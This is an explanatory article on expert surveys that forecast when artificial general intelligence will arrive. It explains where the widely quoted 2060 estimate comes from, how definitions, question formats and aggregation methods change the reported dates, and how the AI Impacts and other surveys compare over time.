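# Expert surveys on when artificial general intelligence will arrive, and where the 2060 estimate comes from

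## What does it mean to say that experts expect AGI by 2060?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive work. Nobody can reliably predict when it will arrive, so researchers have repeatedly surveyed people who work in the field. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, counted 19 such surveys, the earliest from 1972, and more have followed. The results usually reach the public as a single year, which for a long time was 2060. That number did come from real surveys, but it leaves out what the experts were asked to imagine, how sure they were, and how hundreds of different answers were combined into one date.

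### What counts as AGI

There is no agreed definition of AGI, and according to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), many of the proposed definitions come from the companies that build the systems. The choice of definition affects whether current systems count as AGI. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) checked the claim that current systems already are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against five families of definition. The claim held under definitions based on task performance. It did not hold under definitions based on psychological testing, the ability to learn new skills, or a ranked scale of capabilities, and the economic definitions could not settle it without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Only one person did the scoring, but the disagreement does not depend on fine judgments, because the definitions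 measure different things.

Survey researchers deal with this by writing a definition into the question, and they often avoid the term AGI. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll of four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom worried that a familiar term would tie their questionnaire to a particular camp, so they coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. This is a fairly low bar, because the machine may fail at many jobs and only has to match an ordinary worker in the rest. Müller and Bostrom later wished they had explained "most", which could refer to most kinds of profession or to the professions that most people work in.

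AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, kept the term HLMI but defined it more strictly. In its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), first run in 2016, HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The definition excludes only work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

A separate group of ESPAI respondents answers a question about "full automation of labor" (FAOL), the point at which machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) reason that occupations are made up of tasks, so HLMI, which covers every task, should imply FAOL or come close to it. Their respondents nevertheless put the two many decades apart.

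Both ESPAI questions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Respondents are therefore estimating when such machines could exist, whether or not any employer uses them. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) emphasise this difference in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND. They note that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. Yet their summary describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment, which the wording of the question excludes. In another chapter, they attach Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI to the AI Impacts results, an easy mistake to make because the same abbreviation is used for two quite different thresholds.

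The main definitions of AGI require AI to handle most professions, every task or every occupation, and other surveys set the bar somewhere among these. Zhang and colleagues asked about machines that can do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a more recent definition, which covers every occupation that is primarily non-physical. The AI must beat a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Someone who expects AI to master office work long before manual work could consistently give a much earlier date for this definition than for "every task".

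### Two ways to ask, and the 50% year

After settling on a definition, a researcher can ask about timing in two ways. A fixed-probabilities question names a probability and asks for a year. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents for the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% probability of HLMI, with answers ranging from 2012 to 5000 and a box marked "never". A fixed-years question names the years and asks for probabilities. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) used both types. Half of those who received the HLMI question gave the probability that it would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years, while the other half got fixed probabilities.

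Surveys can ask for the year by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has a 50% chance of arriving, or for the chance that it arrives by a fixed year, such as 2060. Someone who sees an even chance of HLMI by 2060 should answer "2060" to the first question and "50%" to the second, but people who are given fixed years tend to give later forecasts.

Either form gives the researcher three pairs of year and probability from each person. AI Impacts then fits a smooth curve to the three points to show how that person's probability of HLMI rises over time. The respondents never see this curve. It comes from the gamma family of distributions, which have two adjustable numbers, too few to match three arbitrary points exactly, as Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Some individual fits are poor, though he found that this hardly changes the combined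 result. A gamma curve also eventually approaches 100%, which, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, misrepresents anyone who thinks HLMI may never happen.

The 50% year is the year in which such a curve reaches 50%, meaning that a person or a combined forecast gives an even chance that the milestone will have been reached by then. Someone whose 50% year is 2060 thinks AGI is as likely to arrive by then as to arrive later or never, and can still think it very unlikely to arrive in 2060 itself.

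The 50% year also doesn't show the spread. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median answers were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%, so a report that mentions only 2040 leaves out a range of about 50 years. Adamczewski recommends never reducing a survey to its 50% year, and suggests quoting two points on the curve, such as the years for 20% and 80%.

Some published years also depend on a condition. The HLMI question in ESPAI includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption. The Forecasting Research Institute reported a median expert forecast of 2050 for its version of AGI, but that forecast was conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Half of 80% is 40%, so the forecast amounts to roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The conditional forecast reached 75% in 2065, or about 60% without the condition. The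 unconditional 50% year therefore falls between 2050 and 2065.

### Three results that go by the name of "median"

News reports and company web pages often say that "the median expert" expects AGI by some year. That year can come from any of three different calculations.

The most literal is the middle respondent's 50% year. Put everyone's 50% years in order and take the one in the middle. Müller and Bostrom's 2040 is a median in this sense, since half of the people who gave a year chose an earlier one and half a later one. The mean of the same answers was 2081. Nobody could choose a year before the survey, while a few people could and did choose years in the very distant future, and those few pull the mean a long way. (Seven people ticked "never" for the 50% question. Müller and Bostrom left them out of both figures.)

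AI Impacts instead averages the probabilities on all the individual curves for each future year. This gives one combined curve, the aggregate forecast, and AI Impacts reports the year in which that curve crosses 50%. That year is the median of the combined distribution, but it is not the middle respondent's answer and may not match anyone's.

In other polls, people pick a date or a range of dates and give no probabilities. The "median" is then the year before which half of them placed the event. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) describes one such poll, sent to 193 fellows of a leading AI association. It offered four answers on when superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would arrive: in the next 10 years, in 10 to 25 years, in more than 25 years, or never. Someone who thinks the chance is 40% within 25 years and 60% after that has to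 choose one answer, so the poll doesn't record the 40% chance of an earlier arrival.

An invented example shows how much the results of the first two calculations can differ. Ada, Ben and Cleo each estimate the probability that AGI will exist by 2040 and by 2060.

| | By 2040 | By 2060 |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 95% | 98% |
| Ben | 30% | 50% |
| Cleo | 25% | 40% |
| Average of the three | 50% | 63% |
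| Middle answer | 30% | 50% |

The averaged curve reaches 50% in 2040. Ada's own 50% year is before 2040, Ben's is 2060 and Cleo's is later still, so the median 50% year is 2060. Both 2040 and 2060 can fairly be called the median of the same three people's forecasts. The average reaches 50% by 2040 because Ada gives AGI a 95% chance of arriving by then, even though Ben and Cleo both think that unlikely. If she had said 60% instead, the average for 2040 would fall below 50%, but the median 50% year would still be 2060.

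If the three pick a date range instead, Ada chooses "before 2060" and Cleo chooses "after 2060" or perhaps "never". Ben has no good answer, and the poll's result depends on which range he happens to choose.

Only one of these people expects AGI by 2040, so it would be wrong to conclude from the averaged curve that half of them do. Published summaries make this kind of inference. Zhang and colleagues reported 2060 as the year in which their combined curve reached 50%. Dilmegani's *When Will AGI/Singularity Happen?* (2025), a page from the research company AIMultiple, states instead that half of the respondents expected the milestone before 2060. That year may be roughly right, because Zhang and colleagues found that their 50% year barely moved when they switched between averaging and a method built on medians. But their 2060 figure does not establish how many respondents expected the milestone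 by then.

### Calendar years and years ahead

A forecast can give a calendar year or a number of years from now, and it is easy to confuse the two. If experts in 2010 say that AGI is 40 years away, and experts in 2020 say the same, the predicted date has moved from 2050 to 2060. Sarma and colleagues describe a similar pattern, which they call a moving horizon, in which forecasters have tended to place AGI about 15 to 25 years away whenever they were asked, though the evidence comes from a small dataset.

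The forecast date can also stay nearly the same while the number of years ahead falls. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) compared the aggregate forecast from 2016, which was 2061, with the one from 2022, which was then 2059. The forecast fell from 45 years ahead to 37, but six of those eight years had passed between the surveys, and only two came from respondents expecting an earlier date.

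A forecast given as a number of years from now is only meaningful alongside the date of the survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the 2016 survey, gave the 50% point for full automation of labor as "122 years from now". Repeating that phrase in 2026 without the survey date would wrongly move the forecast a decade later. Forecasts are also hard to compare when some are given in years from now and others as calendar years. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that the median forecast on Metaculus, a website where members of the public submit predictions, went from 50 years away in 2020 to the year 2033 in February 2026. In calendar years, that is a move from about 2070 to 2033.

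Fixed-years questions refer to different dates depending on when they are asked. "Within 20 years" meant by 2036 to someone answering in 2016 and by 2043 to someone answering in 2023, so the raw percentages from two rounds of the same survey are for different dates. Researchers fit a curve to each answer partly to get around this, because a curve gives a probability for any year.

### What people mean by an "industry survey"

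The 2060 figure often comes with the label "industry survey", and people use those words for at least four kinds of document.

A company may pay for or run a poll of experts from outside industry. For example, Emerj, which publishes research on business uses of AI, surveyed 32 researchers with PhDs for *When Will We Reach the Singularity?* It asked when they expected the "singularity", a hypothetical point at which computer intelligence surpasses human intelligence with profound consequences. Of the respondents, 45% chose a date before 2060, 34% chose a later date, and 21% thought it unlikely ever to occur. The median falls before 2060 only if those who answered "unlikely ever" are excluded, which raises the share who chose a date before 2060 to 57%.

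A survey of a company's own staff is much better evidence of views at that company than of views across the field, even if it uses the same wording as a broader survey. *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* mentions a 2023 survey of employees at the AI company Conjecture, in which every respondent expected AGI before 2035. People who expect AGI soon have more reason than most to join such a company, and its chief executive had already put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50%.

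Other "industry surveys" involve no new questions. AIMultiple's page mostly compiles academic surveys that other people ran, under a headline figure of 8,590 predictions. That total combines 5,288 surveyed experts, 3,290 participants in Metaculus questions and 12 well-known individuals. The Metaculus number is a sum over four questions, so one person may be counted several times. The large total does not make the result more precise, because respondents answered questions about different milestones, in different years.

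The last kind is a list of public statements by the 12 individuals, mainly company founders and executives. It gives 2026 as Elon Musk's date for an AI smarter than the smartest human, and 2035 as the date for Sam Altman of OpenAI, which Dilmegani derives from a remark about "a few thousand days". No one asked these people the same question or gave them the same definition, and they are on the list because they are famous. Dilmegani expects entrepreneurs to be more optimistic than researchers because entrepreneurs benefit from increased interest in AI.

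## What have the AI Impacts surveys asked and found?

AI Impacts ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The questions were nearly identical each time, so readers can compare answers across years, which is unusual for surveys about AGI. Zhang and colleagues ran a follow-up in 2019, for example, but they changed the definition of HLMI, so AI Impacts doesn't treat most of their data as directly comparable with its own.

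Results are available for three of the four rounds. The 50% year for HLMI hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, when it was about 2060, but fell to 2047 in 2023.

### Who runs the surveys and who pays for them

Katja Grace has led all four rounds. She co-founded AI Impacts and leads its research team, according to TIME's *Katja Grace*. AI Impacts is a nonprofit, though some of her co-authors have worked at the universities of Oxford, Yale and Bonn.

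The surveys still count as academic research, mainly because outsiders can check them. AI Impacts publishes its questions and the anonymised answers. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the 2016 results in 2018, and the 2022 and 2023 results in October 2025. Adamczewski was able to reanalyse the 2023 answers and release his own code, and AI Impacts introduced his work in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

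Journal publication has been slow, and most readers first saw the results elsewhere. AI Impacts posted its first report on the 2022 round on 3 August 2022, the day the survey closed. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) released a preprint on the 2023 round in January 2024, 21 months before the journal version.

Grace and colleagues name two funders in their journal article, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both of which also fund AI safety work. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) explains that the FTX Future Fund encouraged the 2022 survey but never paid for it, because FTX went bankrupt.

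In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025, Grace addresses whether the surveys lean towards what such funders would like to hear. She writes that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, which leaves little reason to please anyone, and that much of it goes to paying respondents to make the sample less biased. Outsiders can't easily verify her account of the incentives, but they can check the wording of the questions. The definition of HLMI has stayed the same since 2016, so a slanted definition might push the date in one direction in every round, but it couldn't explain why the date moved between rounds.

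### Who is invited, and how

To recruit experts, AI Impacts looks for the email addresses of everyone who published at leading AI venues in the previous year, regardless of reputation, and writes to them individually.

The 2016 list had 1,634 authors from two machine learning conferences, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, and 352 of them replied. In 2022 AI Impacts used the same two conferences but split the authors at random with another team running its own survey. It contacted about 4,271 people and heard from 738. In 2023 AI Impacts added the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the journal JMLR, and found addresses for 20,066 authors, 92% of the total. Of these, 2,778 answered at least one question.

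The invitation is deliberately vague because people with strong views about AGI might be keener than others to respond. The 2016 email did not mention the survey's content or goals, and the 2023 email gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Some recipients can still work out the subject, since the invitation lists the organisers' affiliations and links to earlier surveys.

The 2016 team also offered respondents a financial reward. In 2023, AI Impacts tested whether paying was worthwhile by drawing two random groups of 1,003 authors from its list and offering payment to only one. After comparing the response rates, it decided to pay everyone $50 for the survey, which takes about 15 minutes. People could take the money as a gift card, a prepaid card or a donation to charity. Grace puts the cost at around $100,000. Her team also announces the survey in advance and sends many reminders.

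### How the questions are divided up

Each respondent sees only part of the questionnaire. At each stage, the survey software randomly assigns people to one of several questions or versions of a question, which lets AI Impacts ask more without making the survey longer. One group is asked about HLMI, and a smaller group is asked about full automation of labor (FAOL). Each person gets either fixed-years or fixed-probabilities questions throughout, to avoid confusion.

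As a result, each forecast is based on answers from far fewer people than took the survey. The 2047 forecast for HLMI comes from 1,714 people, and the 2023 survey's forecast for FAOL comes from 774. According to AI Impacts, people who saw an ordinary question in 2023 answered it 96% of the time on average, and 90% answered even the most-skipped question, although some critics have taken the smaller numbers to mean that most respondents skipped the questions. Because the assignment is random, the smaller groups should hold much the same views as all respondents, but their averages are less precise.

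The team tests its wording by having people explain aloud what they think each question means as they take the survey. In 2022 it also gave earlier participants the questions they had answered before, to compare each person's answers over time.

### What HLMI and FAOL require

HLMI is a demanding standard. It includes surgery and house wiring as well as office work, and difficulty with a single task would be enough to delay it. A robot that outperformed surgeons but cost twice as much would not qualify. But the definition does not require a single system that can do everything. A large collection of specialised machines would meet it, even though many people would hesitate to call that AGI.

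*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, which reports the 2016 survey, points out that surveys with easier definitions, such as Müller and Bostrom's, should produce earlier dates, other things being equal.

Respondents were told to assume that science continues without major disruption, so the forecast excludes wars and similar catastrophes. It is less clear whether a government ban on training larger AI models would count as a disruption, and respondents may have interpreted the instruction in different ways.

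The FAOL question comes last in a series. Respondents first estimate when machines could take over the jobs of truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then choose an existing occupation that they expect to be among the last to become automatable, and estimate a date for it. The HLMI group skips these steps, and only that group is told to assume that science continues undisrupted. These differences may help explain why two such similar milestones get such different dates, a gap that seems at least partly due to wording.

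### The results of the first three rounds

The table shows the years in which the aggregate forecasts reach each probability. The years for the 2016 survey are the survey date plus the published number of years ahead.

| Round | Respondents | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2025 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2029 | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 |
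| 2023 | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

The 10% dates come from the same averaged curves as the 50% dates, not from a typical respondent. Between 2016 and 2022, the 10% date moved four years later, while the 50% date barely changed. In 2023, the 10% date moved only two years earlier, while the 50% date moved about 13 years earlier. The chance that respondents gave to HLMI arriving in the 2030s and 2040s therefore changed most in 2023, and the chance of HLMI within the next few years changed much less.

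The FAOL forecast moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in 2023, so more than half of the 2023 drop reversed the earlier rise. The forecast is also less reliable than the one for HLMI, because fewer people answer the question and the dates are so far off. Half of the respondents get fixed-years questions, which usually go no further than 50 years ahead. For them, a 50% year in the next century depends on extending a fitted curve well beyond the years they were asked about.

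AI Impacts had not analysed the FAOL answers when it released the 2022 results. It warned in its report that the HLMI date was probably earlier than an overall estimate from the survey would be. The 2164 figure came out only with the 2023 results. By then, *The New York Times*, *The Economist* and several other publications had cited the 2022 survey.

Grace and her colleagues also estimated the date less directly, by asking researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. Someone who had seen a quarter of the distance covered in five years would need another 15 years at the same pace, if the field had started from nothing. In 2023 the median projection from these answers was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years from the direct HLMI question than to the 93 years for FAOL. The comparison is rough because the 19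 years apply to one area at a time and the calculation ignores any acceleration, although 60% of respondents said that progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time working in it.

### Why the published figures don't always match

The 2022 forecast for HLMI has been published as both 2059 and 2060. AI Impacts originally reported a wait of 36.6 years, rounded it to 37 and added that to 2022, which gave 2059. Grace and colleagues give 2060 in the journal article, but elsewhere in it they still describe the forecast as 37 years. They don't explain the discrepancy, which might come from rounding or a small change in how they processed the data. Both dates come from the same survey and are essentially the same forecast. The later drop to 2047 is 12 or 13 years, depending on which date is used.

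The 2016 results have similar inconsistencies. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives the wait for FAOL as 120 years in the abstract and 122 years in the main text, which would mean 2136 or 2138. The later article uses 2136. The main result for HLMI was 45 years, or 2061, but the 2016 team gave their respondents' prediction as 2057 when comparing their findings with a survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh. They don't say how they arrived at 2057.

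AI Impacts' 2022 report also described the timeline as "about eight years shorter" than in 2016. Six of those years had passed between the surveys, so the forecast date had moved only two years earlier, or one year if the 2022 forecast was really 2060. The 2025 article gives calendar dates instead and describes the move as one year.

The 2023 result holds up under the same check. The forecast wait fell by 13 years, from 37 to 24, though little more than a year had passed between the surveys.

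### The drop from 2060 to 2047

A forecast can shift between two surveys just because different people answered. To check whether chance could explain the drop, Grace and colleagues used Yuen's test, which compares the averages of two groups after removing the highest and lowest answers from each. A few people who expect HLMI many centuries from now could otherwise dominate the average.

The test gave a p-value of .0001 for HLMI. If researchers' views had not changed, a difference this large would turn up in about one comparison in 10,000. For FAOL the p-value was .0052, or about one in 200. Both tests cover only the half of the sample who answered fixed-probabilities questions. These respondents had stated their own 50% year, so the comparison did not need a fitted curve.

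The shift to an earlier date, though statistically significant, could have come from surveying different people rather than from anyone changing their mind. AI Impacts had gone from two venues to six, and researchers who published at the four new ones might have expected HLMI sooner. Grace and colleagues checked this by looking separately at the 58% of the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. Their opinions were very similar to those of the full sample, so the wider list of venues is unlikely to explain the shift.

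Researchers were more likely reacting to what had happened in AI between the surveys, a period AI Impacts called "an eventful fourteen months". OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models, and in May the Center for AI Safety published a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Governments were also beginning to discuss regulation.

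Some researchers may have been impressed by what the new systems could do, while others may have been influenced by how seriously people around them had started to take the subject. The survey results can't separate these influences. One result suggests that researchers didn't see a sudden acceleration in their own areas. The share who reported faster progress in the second half of their time in their area was 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023, down from 67% in 2016. But this question covers a whole career, so even a remarkable year would take time to affect the answers.

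Forecasts for individual tasks, such as folding laundry, moved earlier by only about one year on average. Most of those tasks already had 50% dates within the next decade or so, which left little room for a 13-year drop. Forecasts for HLMI had much more room to move, and much less evidence constrained them.

### How much the respondents disagreed

The average forecast fell, but researchers still disagreed widely. The published graphs show individual forecasts as thin lines around the aggregate, and these lines are spread far apart in both 2022 and 2023. The confidence interval around the aggregate is narrower in 2023 because the sample was almost four times as large. This interval shows how precisely the survey measured the average opinion, not how much researchers agreed.

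Grace and colleagues acknowledge that when people give such different answers to the same question, most of them can't be close to the truth. The average could still be reasonably accurate, as averages of many rough guesses sometimes are, provided the errors don't all lean the same way. Grace and colleagues also note that their respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting, and advise against treating the predictions as a reliable guide. They justify running the survey on the grounds that AI researchers know the technology and have watched it develop, so their guesses are better informed than most.

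Respondents in 2023 expected HLMI much sooner than those in earlier rounds did, but their views about what would follow it were similar. In all three rounds, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI. The median chance of this happening within 30 years was 50% in 2016 and 60% in both later rounds. The median chance of a long-run outcome as bad as human extinction was 5% every time.

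### The missing 2024 round

AI Impacts carried out a fourth survey in 2024 but does not appear to have published the results as of November 2026. In July, AlexChalk (2025) asked other forum users for more recent data in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied that the 2024 results should be out soon. On 31 October 2025, she wrote in the FAQ that they were "coming soon". She wrote the FAQ partly to prevent misunderstandings when the results appeared.

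The 2024 survey results were still unavailable in spring 2026. On Manifold, a prediction market site, users had been betting on what the survey would show about the risk of extinction. In March 2026 the creator of that market, *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), decided to extend its deadline to wait for the results. By May 2026, AI Impacts had posted nothing on its blog since the FAQ.

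The delay matters because the survey asks nearly the same questions every time. Three rounds aren't enough to tell whether the 2023 drop was a one-off reaction to ChatGPT or the start of a longer trend, but the 2024 answers could help show which it was. The newest published ESPAI forecast dates from October 2023, and Sarma and colleagues still cited its estimate of a 50% chance by 2047 in their April 2026 review.

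## What have other academic surveys found?

Surveys outside the ESPAI series have put the year with a 50% chance of AGI anywhere from 2030 to 2076. Zhang and colleagues reviewed the surveys published before their own and noticed that the dates had been getting later. Every combined forecast was later than 2030, and most fell between 2035 and 2050. Most of those made since 2016, however, fell between 2040 and 2070.

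Most of the earlier polls went to small groups with a special interest in the subject, while several of the later ones went to authors at large AI conferences. The definitions also changed, and nobody put the same question to the same people twice until 2019. The difference in results may therefore not mean that researchers became more cautious.

### Early polls, 1972 to 2011

In 1972, Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, asked 67 British and American computer scientists how many years it would take to build computers with the intelligence of a human adult. He published little more than a graph. Müller and Bostrom took five figures from it: nobody chose five years, 1% chose ten, 17% chose 20, 19% chose 50 and 25% chose more than 50. These add up to only 62%, so they don't give a reliable median.

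Müller and Bostrom also obtained unpublished results from AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College held 50 years after the workshop there that launched the field. The audience voted on when machines would first be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 voters, 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never". Only nine expected it within 25 years.

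Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel got much earlier dates from a paper questionnaire that 21 people filled in at a 2009 conference on AGI. They asked about several abilities separately. As Müller and Bostrom summarise the results, respondents gave AI a 50% chance of passing the school exams of a nine-year-old by 2030, passing a Turing test (convincing people in conversation that it is human) by 2040, and doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045.

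None of these abilities is quite the same as AGI. A machine could converse convincingly and still be unable to do most jobs, while almost no human can do Nobel-level research. Anyone who cites this survey for a single AGI date has therefore had to choose one of the three. The sample is also tiny, and people who attend a conference on AGI are more likely than most AI researchers to think it achievable.

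Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom ran a similar poll at another conference in 2011. They asked by what year there would be a 50% chance that "human-level machine intelligence" existed, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress. The median of 35 replies was 2050. According to Müller and Bostrom, many of the same people had been at the 2009 conference, so the later date is weak evidence of a difference between the two communities.

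### Müller and Bostrom, 2012 and 2013

Müller and Bostrom wanted a larger sample that didn't depend on a single meeting. They invited about 550 people from four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two AGI conferences in Oxford, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. They received 170 replies, a response rate of 31%. They counted replies from people in more than one group once for each group, so the number of individuals may be slightly lower. The conference groups, whose meetings one or both of them had organised or hosted, provided 115 of the replies.

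Before asking for dates, they asked which research approaches would contribute most to HLMI, which they defined as a machine able to do most professions. They hoped this would get respondents thinking about what HLMI would involve. Cognitive science was the most popular choice, at 48%. Another 40% chose artificial neural networks, the basis of today's leading systems, and about a third chose methods that were still completely unknown. These choices had no notable correlation with the dates people gave. Respondents who favoured neural networks, for instance, didn't expect HLMI especially early or late.

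The median year for a 50% chance was 2040, but Müller and Bostrom also describe the result as "around 2040-2050" because the four groups' medians fell in that range. Later writers have quoted both versions.

The 2040 figure may leave out some of the strongest sceptics. About 30 people ticked a box saying that no method would ever contribute to HLMI, but only seven ticked "never" for the 50% question. Some of the others may have skipped the date question, or given a year despite their earlier answer. Including the seven, as later than every date, would move the median later, but probably not by much, since they were only 4% of the sample.

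### Etzioni, 2016, and Walsh, 2017

The computer scientist Oren Etzioni doubted that these groups represented leading researchers. In 2016 he ran the four-option poll on superintelligence among fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which gives that honour to a small share of its members. He defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field.

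Eighty of the 193 fellows replied. None expected superintelligence within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% said it would never arrive. Etzioni counted the last two groups, 92.5% of respondents, as believing that superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon.

However, the "more than 25 years" option covered everything from 2041 onwards, and Müller and Bostrom's median respondent would probably have chosen it too. That respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. They gave machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions a 10% chance of following within two years of HLMI and a 75% chance within 30, so superintelligence by 2041 would have seemed unlikely to them. The two polls disagree much less about timing than Etzioni's summary suggests, although a quarter of the fellows answered "never".

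Toby Walsh's survey in early 2017, reported in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, is easier to compare with Müller and Bostrom's because he used their definition of HLMI and also asked by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of it. He heard from 200 AI researchers, 101 robotics researchers and 548 readers of a news website. The median year given for a 50% chance was 2061 among the AI researchers, 2065 among the robotics researchers and 2039 among the readers.

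The AI researchers' median in Walsh's survey was 21 years later than the median in Müller and Bostrom's. Both surveys used the same definition, and AI hadn't had a bad few years between them. The gap most likely arose because Walsh reached different people, mainly people who had written technical papers.

His result also casts doubt on how closely researchers attend to definitions. The 2016 ESPAI forecast was also 2061, although its much stricter definition of HLMI should have produced a later date. The two surveys used different samples and arithmetic, which may have hidden a real effect of the definition. Still, because their definitions differ so much, their agreement on about 2060 isn't the confirmation that two measurements of the same thing would provide.

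### Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018

In the summer of 2018, Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed people attending three conferences, two large general AI meetings and one devoted to human-level AI, and used 165 responses. They defined their milestones by the share of "human tasks" that AI could do, where human tasks are all tasks that people are currently paid to do.

The median respondent thought about 22% of these tasks could already be automated, and that the share would rise to 40% in five years and 60% in ten. The median forecast was a 50% chance of AI systems able to automate 90% of tasks within 25 years (by 2043), and 99% of tasks within 50 years (by 2068).

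Respondents thus expected the last nine percentage points to take as long as everything before them. If researchers think about automation in roughly this way, a definition that allows a few exceptions could give a date decades earlier than one that allows none. Both forecasts come from the same respondents, so differences in who answered can't explain the gap.

### Zhang and colleagues, 2019

Zhang and colleagues found that experts gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060. Zhang's team worked mainly at universities and policy institutes, including the Centre for the Governance of AI, and designed the survey partly as a follow-up to the 2016 ESPAI.

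In September 2019 they wrote to all 2,652 authors who had published at the 2018 meetings of ICML and NeurIPS, the same conferences AI Impacts had used. A technical error left some questions out of part of the survey, so they sent a corrected version in March 2020. In total, 524 people (20%) replied.

Zhang and colleagues removed 214 respondents who hadn't answered the forecasting questions, two who had typed unintelligible text where a number was needed, and 12 who had given impossible probabilities, such as a lower chance of HLMI existing within 20 years than within 10. Of the 296 who remained, 289 gave usable forecasts for HLMI.

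#### What the 2060 forecast refers to

Zhang and colleagues kept the abbreviation HLMI but used it for "human-level" instead of "high-level" machine intelligence. They defined it as machines doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker. This definition is easier to satisfy than the ESPAI one in at least two ways. Machines can still be unable to do nearly a tenth of the tasks, and they can cost more than the workers they outperform.

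The summary at the start of their article describes the milestone differently, as machines that can do "every or almost every task humans are able to do currently". This wording leaves out the restriction to economically relevant tasks and makes the 10% allowance easy to miss. Someone who read only the summary could easily think the 2060 forecast was about machines that can do everything.

Some respondents were asked for the probability at 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and the others were asked for the year at which fixed probabilities would be reached. Zhang and colleagues fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers. They then drew a single curve using the median shape parameter and the median scale parameter, and it reached a 50% probability in 2060.

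The researchers' plan, filed before the analysis, was to average everyone's probabilities, as AI Impacts does. They changed the method because there was evidence that the new one gives more accurate forecasts and is less affected by extreme answers. The change barely affected the 50% year, so there is little reason to worry that they chose the method to get the result they wanted.

#### Did researchers' views change between 2016 and 2019?

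To compare their forecast with the 2016 one, Zhang and colleagues recalculated the 2016 result using their own method and got 2058 instead of the published 2061. Their own forecast of 2060 was therefore two years later, but the difference between the two curves was not statistically significant.

The paper on the 2019 survey concluded that opinion had been stable. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the 2019 definition was easier to meet and should have produced an earlier date if opinion hadn't changed. Researchers could have come to expect AGI later without the forecast date moving. However, the 2022 ESPAI used the original definition and also produced a date close to 2060, so a large hidden change is unlikely.

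Forecasts for some specific achievements did change a lot. In 2016, respondents gave AI a 50% chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059. In 2019, respondents gave it the same chance by 2034. The 2019 respondents also expected AI to assemble any LEGO set and compose a Top 40 song earlier than the 2016 respondents had. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the earlier date for the bestseller may reflect progress with transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models.

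Researchers could bring their forecast for a bestselling novel forward by 25 years and leave HLMI where it was because the date for HLMI depends mostly on the tasks they expect to take longest. Better writing does little to bring forward the date for wiring a house. The 2023 ESPAI found the opposite pattern, with a large shift for HLMI and a small one for individual tasks.

#### The people who answered twice

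Zhang and colleagues also contacted all 352 people who had responded in 2016. As far as they knew, no previous AI forecasting survey had gone back to the same respondents. Comparing each person's answers from the two surveys can show whether individuals have changed their minds.

Of the 352, 84 replied, and Zhang and colleagues could match 49 of them to usable answers from 2016. These people got the 2016 definition and the same type of question as before, so anyone given fixed years then was given them again.

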